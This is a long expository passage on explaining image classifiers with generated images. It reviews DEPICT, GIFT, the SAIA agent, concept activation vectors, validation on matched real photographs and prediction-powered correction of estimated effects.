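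The experimenter needs to fix the reporting threshold beforehand, or choose it on one group of known-rule classifiers and count errors on another. One way to set it is with a significance test. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) proposes a permutation test for the measured response, and includes a cat-and-dog task with a planted link between fur colour and the label. Such a test guards against chance, but not against a confound like the one in the third row of the table.

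### DEPICT: shuffling a concept across captions

Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, adapted a method for models that work on tables of data. To find out whether a medical model uses age, an analyst can shuffle the age column so that patients get each other's ages, and see how much worse the predictions become. Nobody can shuffle the couches in a set of photographs this way, but shuffling them in the captions is easy. The procedure is as follows:

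1. Take test photographs with labels for the concepts they show, and turn the labels into captions such as "2 person, 1 couch".
2. Generate an image from each caption and measure the classifier's performance on these images.
3. Shuffle one concept across the captions. As many captions as before mention a couch, but they are different ones.
4. Generate new images and measure the performance again.
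5. Repeat the shuffling, 25 or 500 times depending on the experiment, and average the results.

importance of a concept = performance with the original captions − average performance with that concept shuffled

We measure performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the label higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Both terms come from generated images, so a shift cancels out if it lowers performance equally in both.

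The only thing this method needs from the classifier is its outputs, but it also needs photographs labelled with concepts and correct answers. Jabbour and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on each dataset to follow the captions.

DEPICT depends on three assumptions, all of which the experimenter can test. First, the captions must be able to express the concepts (permutable concepts). Second, the classifier must perform about as well on the generated images as on the photographs (effective generation). Third, shuffling one concept must leave the others unchanged (independent permutation). A second network trained to recognise the listed concepts is used to test this third assumption. After couches are shuffled among the captions, its predictions should no longer match the original couch labels, but they should still match the labels for televisions and people.

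The last check tests directly for confounding attributes. If the generator added a television to every picture with a couch, shuffling the couches would also shuffle the televisions, and the second network would detect the change. It only detects things on its list, so it would miss a change in the lighting or the style of the room.

### How well DEPICT recovered the rules

Most of the target classifiers first predicted which listed concepts were in the image, then computed a weighted sum of those predictions. The weights therefore show what the classifier uses. Jabbour and colleagues multiplied each weight by the standard deviation of its concept's predictions, which makes sense because shuffling a rare concept changes few images.

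The easiest experiment used pictures of coloured circles and rectangles, and 100 classifiers that each had random weights for six kinds of shape. The next used COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled everyday objects. Fifteen classifiers learned to recognise a "home or hotel" scene from photographs chosen so that one object, such as a couch or a person, always went with the answer. Six other classifiers, called "mixed", learned six types of scene from the whole training set and could rely on any combination of 15 objects.

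The table gives the correlation between each method's importance values and the true ones, with 95% intervals for DEPICT. In the middle column, the true values come instead from shuffling the predicted concepts inside the classifier, which requires no generated images. LIME is an older method that highlights the image regions that affect the prediction.

| Classifiers | DEPICT and the weights | DEPICT and shuffling inside the classifier | LIME and the weights |
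|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.93) | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.98) | 0.73 |
| COCO, one main object | 0.73 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.95) | 0.15 |
| COCO, mixed | 0.35 (−0.05 to 0.66) | 0.49 (−0.01 to 0.79) | 0.27 |

For the classifiers with one main object, the correlation rises from 0.73 to 0.90 when both methods shuffle, so much of the shortfall at 0.73 probably arises because weights and shuffling measure importance differently. For the mixed classifiers, the correlation is only 0.49 even when both methods shuffle, so using generated images seems to cause much of the error. The intervals for these six mixed classifiers are so wide that DEPICT may be no better than LIME, or may not be recovering the weights at all.

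Three of the six mixed classifiers failed the check for effective generation, although all six passed the check for independent permutation. An experimenter who sees such a failure on an ordinary classifier should stop without reporting a ranking.

The check was also more lenient for the shapes than the main text implies. In the supplement, the target classifiers have a median AUROC of 0.91 on generated images and a lower quartile of 0.84, so about a quarter of them scored 0.84 or less, although the main text puts every AUROC above 0.88. DEPICT still recovered their weights well, which suggests that some loss of performance is tolerable when the rule is simple.

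These experiments provide little evidence about how often DEPICT produces false findings. The shape classifiers had random weights between 0 and 1, so almost all of them used all six shapes to some extent. The closest to a negative case were the classifiers with one main object. DEPICT gave the other 14 objects low importance, which is encouraging, and it did the same for three classifiers trained without the two-part design. But the rate of false findings can't be calculated from the published correlations, because they also reflect misses and errors in the size of an effect.

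### A confound in chest X-rays

Jabbour and colleagues also tested three classifiers that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. They chose the training data so that pneumonia always went with one property of the patient: a body mass index over 30, an age over 60, or being female. Each prompt gave that property followed by the radiologist's report, and they shuffled the property among the prompts.

| AUROC | Body mass index | Age | Sex |
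|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Generated X-rays | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Generated, property shuffled | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The drops are large, and the classifiers passed the check for effective generation. However, shuffling these properties also changed how well the second network recognised lung opacities and lung lesions, which a pneumonia classifier ought to use. The generator had probably learned that some findings are more common in older or heavier patients. Jabbour and colleagues warn that this may confound the results, but still conclude that the classifiers use the three properties "in some way".

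The conclusion is plausible here because the classifiers were built to use those properties. With an ordinary pneumonia classifier, a similar drop could come from the lung findings. No experiment tested a classifier trained on data in which pneumonia is equally common in both sexes and all age groups. If that classifier's performance also fell when age was shuffled, the size of the fall would show how much of the drop from 0.85 to 0.59 to attribute to the lung findings.

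Another problem is that the report may mention the patient's age. The prompt then contradicts itself, and the generator may follow either part. Jabbour and colleagues use the second network to make sure the property changed.

### GIFT: finding a rule and then testing it

DEPICT requires a list of concepts. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, describe a method that also finds the candidates. It has four stages:

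1. For each of many photographs, a program searches for a small change that reverses the classifier's answer. This requires gradients.
2. A captioning model describes the difference between the original and the changed image, for example "the red thing became purple".
3. A language model reads all the descriptions, together with the direction in which the answer changed, and proposes general rules such as "class 1 means that a red object is present".
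4. An image editor adds the concept to photographs that lack it and removes it from those that have it, and the classifier scores the results.

Before the last stage, a filter that uses less compute discards concepts whose presence in unedited images is only weakly associated with the classifier's answer. The last stage then estimates the causal concept effect of each remaining concept. The classifier's answer counts as 0 or 1, so a concept that determines every answer has an effect of 100% if every edit works.

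The method sensibly separates the search from the testing. A search for image changes that reverse the classifier's answer can pick up the generator's biases, as optimised prompts do, but here it only supplies candidates to test. In the main experiment, a GAN made the changed images and an adapted Stable Diffusion made the test edits, so a bias in one generator was less likely to affect both stages.

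That experiment used CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple coloured objects in metal or rubber. Zablocki and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each of six rules, such as "the image contains a cyan object". In the February 2025 version of the paper, which predates the final journal version, GIFT ranked the true rule first in 11 of 12 cases. When the captioning model described each image separately instead of describing the change, GIFT found the true rule in only four.

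| True rule | Measured effect, ResNet | Measured effect, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Purple object | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Yellow rubber object | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| Cyan object | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Red metal object | Not found | 70.7% |
| Rubber object | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| Metal object | 24.2% | 37.4% |

In the failed case, the language model proposed "red object" (effect 42.9%) and "metal object" (11.6%) separately. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the effect rose to 61.6%, so the fourth stage could detect the true rule once someone proposed it.

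### How far the editor explains the shortfall

All of these rules should have an effect near 100%, but the measured effects are between 24% and 72%. The classifiers may have learned their rules imperfectly, the edits may have failed, or the model that detects which photographs already show the concept may have made mistakes.

The shortfall seems to come mainly from the edits and the labels. The two networks have quite different designs, but their effects for the same rule are usually within five percentage points of each other. This agreement would be a coincidence if the classifiers' own mistakes caused most of the shortfall. The exception is "metal object", where the effects differ by 13 points, so the classifier must contribute something there.

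An editor that can edit only one object at a time would also explain the low effects for the two materials. Suppose each scene has five objects, half of all objects are metal, and one in eight is cyan. Adding or removing one object can change whether a scene contains metal only if the scene has no metal objects or exactly one, which is true of 19% of scenes (6 in 32). For cyan, the figure is 88%. Even a perfect classifier and perfect single-object edits would therefore produce a low effect for metal and a high one for cyan. The measured effect for cyan is still about 25 points lower than this, which failed edits and other errors could account for.

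This calculation shows that the editor could account for the pattern, but it doesn't establish that it did. The measured effects alone aren't enough to determine exactly how much of the shortfall came from the editor. CLEVR scenes are computer-rendered, so an experimenter could test this directly by rendering each scene with and without the metal objects and keeping everything else identical. The effect on these pairs would show how well the classifier learned its rule. The difference between that effect and the effect on edited images would come from the editor and any labelling errors.

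Weak edits also make it hard to choose a threshold. The partial rule "red object" had an effect of 42.9%, higher than the true rule's effect in four of the other classifiers. Any threshold low enough to accept "metal object" for the classifier where it is the true rule would therefore also accept the incomplete rule "red object". Ranking the candidates for one classifier avoids this problem, but some candidate will always rank first, even if none is right.

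Zablocki and colleagues partly address this problem by measuring, alongside the average effect, how often an edit changes the answer in the expected direction. The two numbers are equal if no edit pushes the answer the other way. For the true rules they differed by at most 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for "red object" and 2.0 for "metal object" in the failed case. However, an overly specific rule also passes this check, and so would a confounding attribute that always pushed the answer in the same direction.

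### A planted bias in driving scenes

GIFT's second test with a planted rule is closer to real use than the first. The classifier decides whether a car can turn right, and earlier researchers had trained it to answer "cannot turn right" when there were vehicles in the left lane. People who studied its inputs and outputs had not noticed this rule. Methods that rely on a language model to suggest candidate explanations also missed it, because left-lane traffic was not among the suggestions.

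GIFT reported "dense traffic" with an effect of 51%, "dense traffic in the left lane" with 45%, and "dense traffic close to the vehicle" with 27%. It found the planted bias, left-lane traffic, but ranked it second, and we can't tell whether the first result is a false finding. The classifier also learned from ordinary labels, so it may respond to traffic in general because traffic is relevant to those labels. Or the editor may usually have put some of the dense traffic in the left lane, triggering the planted bias. Experimenters who know only one of a classifier's rules can count how often a method misses that rule, but they can't count false findings.

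### SAIA: an agent that designs the experiments

Language models can also choose the experiments. MAIA, an early system of this kind from 2024, could generate images, edit them, run them through a vision model and revise its hypotheses. It is still in use, and *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a MAIA agent for 25 rounds to name the concepts inside a network.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor called SAIA. The user gives it a classifier and a target object, such as a tie. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looks at real photographs that the classifier scores highly, proposes attributes that might affect the score, and writes short programs that generate or edit images to test them. The editing tool's instructions advise using "replace" instead of "remove" in requests, which should avoid some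 of the trouble generators have with negation.

MAIA stopped once it reached a conclusion, whereas SAIA tests its conclusion on new images. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again. Most runs take two to four rounds, and the limit is ten.

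The benchmark has 130 classifiers with 18 types of planted reliance, including reliance on colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each classifier combines two existing models, one that detects the object and one that checks for the planted attribute. For example, a bird detector built to prefer beaches gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a reduced score to a bird elsewhere. Some classifiers have unusual preferences, such as for ties worn by women, to test whether the agent merely repeats common associations.

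Li and colleagues measured success in two ways. The first, the predictiveness score, is the share of 20 newly generated images for which an explanation correctly predicts whether the classifier's score will be high or low. SAIA's predictiveness score rose over the rounds and ended above MAIA's, though it was lower for the unusual preferences and for weaker reliance. For the second measure, GPT-4 chose which of two explanations was closer to the true rule. With strong reliance, it chose SAIA's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the competing method, a modest advantage over the 50% expected if there were no difference.

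Ten additional classifiers relied on two attributes. Five required both, for example a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of them. The other five accepted either attribute, and SAIA found both attributes in one classifier, one attribute in another, and neither in the remaining three. One of these five accepted wooden benches or benches on beaches, but SAIA concluded that it preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. MAIA never found both attributes. Each group had only five classifiers, and four successes out of five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

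### A false explanation can predict well

Generator bias can raise the predictiveness score of a wrong explanation, because the score is computed on generated images. The classifier from the original collar example responds only to the background, but suppose an agent concludes that it prefers collars. The generator then makes ten new images with collars, eight of them set indoors, and ten without, four of them set indoors. If indoor scores count as high and outdoor scores as low, the explanation is right about 8 images in the first group and 6 in the second, which gives a predictiveness score of 70%. The correct explanation would score 100%, but an agent that never considers the background has no way to know that.

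The same applies to SAIA's own test, since the average scores of the two sets would again be 0.82 and 0.66. Whether this gap is large enough depends on the threshold. The language model also writes the two sets of prompts without pairing them, so they may already describe different scenes.

Li and colleagues tested two kinds of generator failure, which few studies of explanation methods do. In one experiment, they replaced half of the prompts with empty text, so that the images were unrelated to the request. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and either ignored the images or changed its approach. It sometimes switched to editing real photographs when the generator failed to follow a prompt.

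In the other experiment, the researchers gave the generator a gender bias. The classifier was a tie detector biased toward ties worn by men. Whenever SAIA's prompt contained "a person", they changed this to "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the right rule every time. It needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, and also with the unmodified generator, which almost always drew a man for "a person wearing a tie". When the generator shared the classifier's bias, the rule was harder to find because there were few women to compare the men with.

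This is good evidence that the agent can overcome a generator bias that hides a real effect, but it doesn't show whether the agent avoids false findings. The researchers applied the same replacement rate to every prompt, so the share of men didn't depend on what else the prompt mentioned and couldn't create a false effect. A harder test would be to change "a person" to "a man" when the prompt mentioned an office and to "a woman" otherwise, then check whether SAIA reported that the tie detector responds more strongly to ties in offices.

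All 130 classifiers had a planted reliance, and the agent's instructions are written as if every classifier has one. The agent is told to "reveal biases in the classifier's behavior" and is given no example of a classifier without any. If no explanation passes the test after ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that came closest. It would therefore probably describe a reliance even for a classifier that has none. An experimenter can reduce this risk by allowing "no reliance found" as an answer and treating an explanation that failed the test as no finding.

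Li and colleagues put the cost of a ten-round run at about $3, so running the missing cases, 60 classifiers without the reported reliance, would cost at most about $180, plus computing time.

### Why success on planted rules may not carry over

Planted rules are usually strong and simple. DEPICT's correlation with the true weights fell from 0.73 to 0.35 when the classifiers could combine objects freely, and these classifiers are the most like ordinary ones. SAIA also did worse when classifiers relied less on the planted attribute and when they accepted either of two attributes. A classifier trained on millions of photographs probably uses many weak, overlapping cues for "pet", so a method that finds one dominant cue may miss most of them.

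GIFT also reports results for an ordinary classifier, with no planted rule, that judged whether a face was old or young. A receding hairline was one of the attributes most closely associated with the answer "old", but editing the hairline had an effect of only 2.0%. Editing glasses had the largest single effect, at 11.5%. Editing both had an effect of 24.6%, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects.

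Zablocki and colleagues suggest that the classifier is robust and doesn't rely too heavily on any single attribute. An effect of 2.0% could also mean that the editor barely changed the hairline. On CLEVR, an effect known to be 100% was once measured at 24%. The face classifier has no known rule to compare with, so the experimenter has to check the edits.

Known-rule tests also favour concepts that are easy to name and draw, because the experimenter chooses the concept to plant and supplies a generator that can produce it. An ordinary classifier may depend on a texture that has no common name or on the spacing between objects, and a low miss rate for collars and beaches does not show whether the method would detect either. In DEPICT and in GIFT's CLEVR experiment, the generators also had extra training on the dataset under study. A general-purpose generator may follow prompts less closely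 or introduce different associations.

The label given to a rule may not describe it exactly. SAIA's benchmark uses a general image-and-text model to decide whether a bird is on a beach. If that model also classifies deserts as beaches, then "beach" only approximates the rule, and an agent that answers "sandy places" should get credit.

Experimenters can bring the test closer to the real case by planting rules in the target classifier. If they have a copy of the network, they can briefly fine-tune it on photographs that link a concept to the label. If they can see only its outputs, they can use SAIA's construction and multiply the target's score by, say, 0.8 whenever a separate detector finds no collar. The method should then report that collars affect the score, or report a larger effect than before. Repeating this with factors closer to 1 shows how weak a reliance the method can still detect.

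The same technique can test for false findings. The experimenter lowers the classifier's score for outdoor scenes instead of for missing collars, then runs the method again. Within a given scene, the classifier treats collars as before, except that its outdoor scores are rescaled. If the reported effect of collars still rises, the generator's link between collars and living rooms is influencing the explanation. None of these studies tried this test, but it requires no gradients or new training and measures the confound on the classifier that the experimenter wants to explain.

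## Confirming the finding on photographs

A method can pass every test on known-rule classifiers and still produce findings that hold only for generated images. To claim that collars raise a classifier's score on photographs, an experimenter has to show the classifier some photographs. The check has five steps:

1. Collect photographs of dogs with and without collars, leaving out any that the classifier trained on, because it may have memorised their labels.
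2. Have people label the collar and the attributes that mattered in the generated images, such as the background, without seeing the scores.
3. Pair each photograph of a collared dog with one of a bare-necked dog that has the same attributes, and set aside photographs that have no partner.
4. Score both photographs in each pair and average the differences.
5. Compare this average with the effect measured on generated images.

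### Collecting and matching photographs

The best photographs are of the kind the classifier will handle in use. If too few of them show collars, the experimenter can take new ones or search for existing ones. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compares these options. Taking photographs gives the most control, but it is slow and may be impossible for a subject such as polar bears.

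Searching for photographs is quick, but many of the results don't match the query. Vendrow and colleagues asked paid workers which pictures showed a given object and which showed a given setting or style, such as snow. Pictures from the Bing search engine met both requirements less often than images from a generator the researchers had adapted to ImageNet. Pictures retrieved from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, showed the setting or style about as often as the generated images but showed the object less often. Photographs therefore need to be checked for the concept, just as generated images do.

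Matching matters because collars are correlated with other features in photographs too. Suppose an experimenter has 100 photographs of dogs with collars, 30 of them indoors, and 100 of dogs without collars, 60 of them indoors. The invented classifier that ignores collars gives indoor photographs a score of 0.9 and outdoor ones 0.5, so the average is 0.62 with collars and 0.74 without, and collars seem to lower the score by 0.12. Matching on background gives 30 indoor pairs and 40 outdoor pairs, and the difference disappears.

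The drawback is that 60 of the 200 photographs go unused. If scores within each background vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, the 70 pairs give a standard error of 0.042. A real effect of 0.12 would then reach statistical significance about 80% of the time.

### When photographs share the generator's bias

In this example, the photographs are biased in the opposite direction from the generated images, where collared dogs are more often indoors. Before matching, collars raise the score by 0.16 on generated images and lower it by 0.12 on photographs. This conflict would give the experimenter a good reason to look for a confound.

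Agreement between generated images and photographs is stronger evidence than either gives alone, provided that the two sources have different confounds. Suppose one in ten candidate concepts affects the classifier, and each source detects 80% of real effects and reports an effect for 30% of the concepts that have none. A positive result on generated images then has a 23% chance of being right. If the two sources' errors are independent, positive results from both have a 44% chance of being right. If matching also cuts the photographs' false positive rate to 5%, the chance rises to 83%. But if the two sources always give the same result, the chance stays at 23%.

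Photographs from the web are the most likely to share the generator's confounds, because generators learn from such pictures. For example, ImageNet's photographs of plates usually show food, but when Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for "a photo of a plate with utensils" and gave Stable Diffusion the same text, nearly all the plates from both sources were empty. If an ImageNet classifier did badly on both sets, an experimenter might conclude that the utensils caused the errors, when the cause could be the missing food.

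The empty plates caused this kind of mistake in another test. An ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates in Stable Diffusion's images of plates in the grass. To make the generated plates look more like ImageNet's, Vendrow and colleagues then used a made-up word learned from ImageNet's plates, much like the class words that TIME learns. Accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it, but only 6% on empty plates. Missing food therefore reduced accuracy much more than grass did.

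Vendrow and colleagues also photographed a real plate to separate the two causes. A plate is cheap, so an experimenter can photograph it in all four combinations of food or no food, on grass or on a table, and measure each effect directly. For a dog's collar, photographing the same dog with the collar on and then off is better than any matching, because the dog, the room and the light stay the same.

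### Whether classifier failures recurred in photographs

Several studies have used generated images to find classifier errors and then looked for the same errors in photographs. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) generated images of a class with Google's Imagen and captioned the ones that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got wrong. They then generated new images from the captions to see which details made the error more common. The classifier mistook flies for bees in 0.0014% of plain images and 0.72% of images with the fly on a flower, and crayfish for chain-link fences in 0.00047% of plain images and 1.73% of images with the crayfish in a net.

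For comparison, Wiles and colleagues collected 30 photographs for each of four Google searches. None of the plain photographs produced either error, but two flies on flowers were classified as bees and four crayfish in nets as fences. Either result alone could easily be chance. Together they are more convincing, because if the flower and the net made no difference, all six errors would fall in those two sets only about 1.4% of the time. However, the researchers did not match the photographs on other attributes.

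Overall error rates were also much higher on photographs. The classifier misclassified 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish in ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 0.48% and 0.93% in plain generated images. Wiles and colleagues suggest this is because the generator produces more typical examples.

They repeated the test on 36 more errors, using up to 100 photographs per search and five ResNet-50 networks. Six of the errors were more common in photographs with the added detail. The table shows four of these six, with the photograph figures averaged over the five networks.

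| Error and added detail | Generated, plain | Generated, with detail | Photographs, plain | Photographs, with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin called a hummingbird, when flying | 0.0032% | 7.35% | 1.10% | 10.31% |
| Chameleon called an agama, when orange and white and holding a stick | 0.15% | 1.01% | 1.70% | 4.35% |
| Lighthouse called a submarine, when on a small island at the horizon | 0.041% | 12.5% | 0.38% | 2.68% |
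| Lighter called a candle, when lit | 5.37% | 41.67% | 0.65% | 2.63% |

The added detail made the lighter error more common in every row, but the size of the increase varied greatly. It was large in generated images and only about two pictures per network in photographs.

The other 30 errors never occurred in the photographs, with or without the added detail. Wiles and colleagues think there were too few photographs. This is plausible for rare errors, since an error with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 photographs. But six of these 30 errors had rates above 10% in generated images with the added detail. For example, the classifier mistook white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs 42% of the time. An error that common would almost certainly appear in 100 photographs. The searches may have returned pictures unlike the generated ones, the five networks may have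 behaved differently from the original, or the error may depend on how feather boas look in Imagen's images.

In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) searched for combinations of viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background that classifiers get wrong. One of the worst was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The classifier VGG16 labelled 25% of Stable Diffusion's images of this scene "snowplow", while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. Metzen and colleagues took ConvNeXt-B's low rate as indirect evidence that the images really showed minivans.

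Metzen and colleagues then picked 16 matching photographs from LAION-5B. VGG16 classified eight of them as snowplows and ConvNeXt-B classified six that way. The error therefore occurs in photographs too, but the large difference between the classifiers almost disappears. ConvNeXt-B's six out of 16 is consistent with a true rate from 15% to 65%, but not with 1%. Anyone who had chosen ConvNeXt-B because of its results on generated images would have been badly misled. They report no comparison set of ordinary minivan photographs, so these results don't show how much of the error comes from the colour, the viewpoint or the snow.

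The later Waterbirds experiment by Carnemolla and colleagues gives more practical support, because words found with generated images were useful for sorting photographs and retraining the classifier. But the experiment doesn't measure how strongly the original classifier responded to the backgrounds.

Generated images are therefore useful for finding errors to check for in photographs. However, the error rates measured on them are poor estimates of the rates on photographs, and sometimes don't even reliably show which classifier is better.

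### Concept activation vectors

Researchers can also compare photographs with generated images inside the classifier. A network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. To represent a concept such as "collar", the experimenter passes pictures of collars and a set of random pictures through the network up to a late layer, then calculates

concept activation vector = average activations for the concept images − average activations for the random images

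The vector is the direction in which the activations tend to move when a picture shows the concept. The original method, TCAV, trains a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the vector. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) found that vectors calculated with linear classifiers can include signals unrelated to the concept.

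TCAV then tests whether moving the activations in this direction would raise the score for a class. Visual-TCAV also estimates how important the concept is for the class. It divides the class score among the network's internal features, weights each feature's share by the feature's strength in the concept vector, and adds up the results over the parts of the image where the concept appears.

The vector includes any average difference between the concept images and the random images. For example, a layer might have only two activations, one for collars and one for indoor scenes. The random images average 0.1 and 0.4. Photographs of collars average 0.9 and 0.4, so subtracting the random averages gives the vector (0.8, 0). Generated images of collars average 0.9 and 0.8, because more of them are indoors, which gives (0.8, 0.4). With the second vector, a classifier that responds only to indoor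 scenes would seem to respond to collars.

The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two it is 0.89, so there can be a confound even when the similarity is fairly high.

### Real and generated examples of 41 concepts

The most detailed comparison is a May 2026 study by Astolfi and colleagues from the Politecnico di Milano, which appeared in the Findings of the CVPR conference. It used 13 patterns, ten materials, ten ImageNet categories and eight other concepts with photographs from search engines. Each concept had 50 to 120 photographs and 200 images from each of three generators: Flux 1.1 Schnell, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

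Astolfi and colleagues assigned each concept to an ImageNet class, such as "dotted" to "dalmatian". They calculated concept vectors from the last two convolutional layers of four classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt. The table gives averages over the concepts. Its second row uses CLIP to compare images of the same concept, and the other rows use Visual-TCAV.

| Measure | Photographs | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
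|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the vector from photographs | – | 0.541 | 0.539 | 0.588 |
| Similarity among images of one concept | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.911 | 0.876 |
| Difference in importance from photographs | – | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Fall in importance after removing the concept | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The similarities in the first row are low but vary a lot between concepts. For cloisters, they were 0.85 with Flux, 0.89 with Stable Diffusion and only 0.39 with GPT-Image-1, whose cloisters also seemed much less important than real ones. For cast iron, no generator exceeded 0.31.

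The second row shows that the generated sets were less varied than the photographs, as the low coverage of many generators would suggest. Astolfi and colleagues also split each concept's images into random groups and compared the vectors from different groups. At every group size, vectors from generated images were more similar to each other than vectors from photographs were. This can give an experimenter false confidence, because repeating the calculation with new generated images will give nearly the same vector even if it points in the wrong direction.

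The gap between the two kinds of image appears smaller when measured with CLIP. The average CLIP similarity between photographs and generated images was 0.67 to 0.71, slightly below the 0.743 among photographs. If Astolfi and colleagues calculated these averages in the same way, a generated image resembles a photograph of the concept almost as much as another photograph does.

The average difference in importance isn't small, since many of the importances measured with photographs were below 0.1. Like cloisters, "spotted" had a larger difference than average. Its importance for dalmatians was 0.171 with photographs and at most 0.032 with generated images, so an experimenter who relied on the generators would greatly underestimate the role of the spots. Generated images can also exaggerate importance. The importance of "kitchen" for the class "waffle iron" was 0.019 with photographs and 0.048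 with GPT-Image-1.

For the last row, Astolfi and colleagues used GPT-Image-1 to remove each concept from photographs of its class, for example the grass around a golf ball, and then measured the concept's importance again. The importance fell about half as much with vectors from generated images as with vectors from photographs. Some of this gap is expected, because importances from the generated vectors usually started lower and had less room to fall.

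The removal step also depends on an image editor, which can have side effects. Astolfi and colleagues checked the edits by comparing each fall in importance with the fall in the classifier's probability for the class. They found a rank correlation of 0.656 and took it as support for the edits. But damage to the object would also lower both importance and probability. One edit removes "sphere" from a golf ball, which probably can't be done without damaging the ball. The study had no neutral edits for comparison.

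It is also unclear how far these findings apply to query-based explanations, because the findings concern the network's internals, not prompt effects. A generator could produce a poor concept vector and still give roughly the right prompt effect, or the reverse. The photographs are an imperfect standard, because pictures of cast iron from a search engine may mostly show frying pans. The study is still good evidence that a classifier can represent generated images of a concept differently from photographs of it, even when the concept is recognisable in the generated images.

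### Fine-tuning the generator on a few photographs

In an earlier study from the same group, *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this gap. They generated concept images from prompts and used an image-and-text model to discard those with errors. The method worked best for simple concepts such as textures. They also fine-tuned a generator (continued its training) on a few real images of each concept.

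The supplement to *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* gives results for 34 concepts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the similarity between generated and real concept vectors for five of them.

| Concept | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pen | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Striped | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Grass | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Cast iron | 0.52 | 0.54 |
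| Steeple | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Across all 34 concepts, average similarity rose from 0.69 to 0.78. It increased for 27 concepts, stayed the same for two and fell for five. Fine-tuning therefore helps most when the generator initially depicts a concept incorrectly, and it can reduce similarity when the generator already depicts the concept well.

Fine-tuning the generator on a few photographs can also introduce a new confound. If all the real pens lie on the same wooden desk, the generator may learn to draw the desk with every pen. Similarity to the real concept vector could then rise because of the desk, especially if the photographs used to compute that vector show the same desk. Experimenters should keep the fine-tuning photographs separate from the ones used to confirm the finding.

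### Correcting the effect with a small matched sample

Matched photographs are often scarce, while generated images are plentiful. The experimenter can use the photographs to estimate the error in the results from the generated images, and then correct those results.

In an invented example, the experimenter has a small number of matched pairs of photographs with and without collars. From a description of each pair's scene, the generator makes a corresponding pair of images. Collars raise the score by 0.15 in the photographs and by 0.23 in their generated counterparts, so the real-minus-synthetic gap is −0.08, with a standard error of 0.03. A separate, much larger set of generated pairs gives an effect of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.01. Then

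corrected effect = 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12

standard error = √(0.01² + 0.03²) = 0.032

The 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.18. The corrected effect is lower than the 0.15 from the photographs alone because the generated counterparts showed a larger effect (0.23) than the large generated set (0.20). That difference suggests that collars happened to matter more than usual in the photographed scenes.

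The correction makes the estimate more precise only if effects in the generated pairs are closely correlated with those in the photographs, with large effects in the same scenes. If the effects vary equally in both kinds of pair and their correlation is r, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × (1 − r)) times the standard error from the photographs alone. The table shows what a gap with a standard error of 0.03 implies.

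| Correlation | Standard error, photographs alone | Standard error, corrected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

The experimenter would do better to use the photographs alone unless the correlation is above about 0.55. Generated images that share only a description with the photographs may not reach that level. Using an image editor to add a collar to the photograph of the bare-necked dog should produce a closer counterpart, because the dog and the scene stay largely the same.

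### Prediction-powered inference

This correction has the same form as prediction-powered inference, a 2023 statistical method for cases where a model can predict a quantity for many items but people have measured it for only a few. The estimate is the average prediction over the large set, plus the average of measurement minus prediction over the small set. In the collar example, the predictions come from the generated pairs and the measurements from the photographs.

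The method works even with inaccurate predictions, because the small set corrects their average error and poor predictions only widen the interval. It requires that both sets represent the same population and that nobody has tuned the predictions on the small set. The first condition fails if a language model invents the scenes for the large set while all the photographs come from one dog park. The experimenter can meet it more closely by randomly sampling the photographs that the classifier handles in use and taking the scenes for the large set from descriptions of them. The matched photographs may still be unrepresentative, because unusual dogs are the least likely to have a match.

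A refined version gives the generated images a weight w, estimated from the small sample:

corrected effect = effect in photographs + w × (effect in the large generated set − effect in the generated counterparts)

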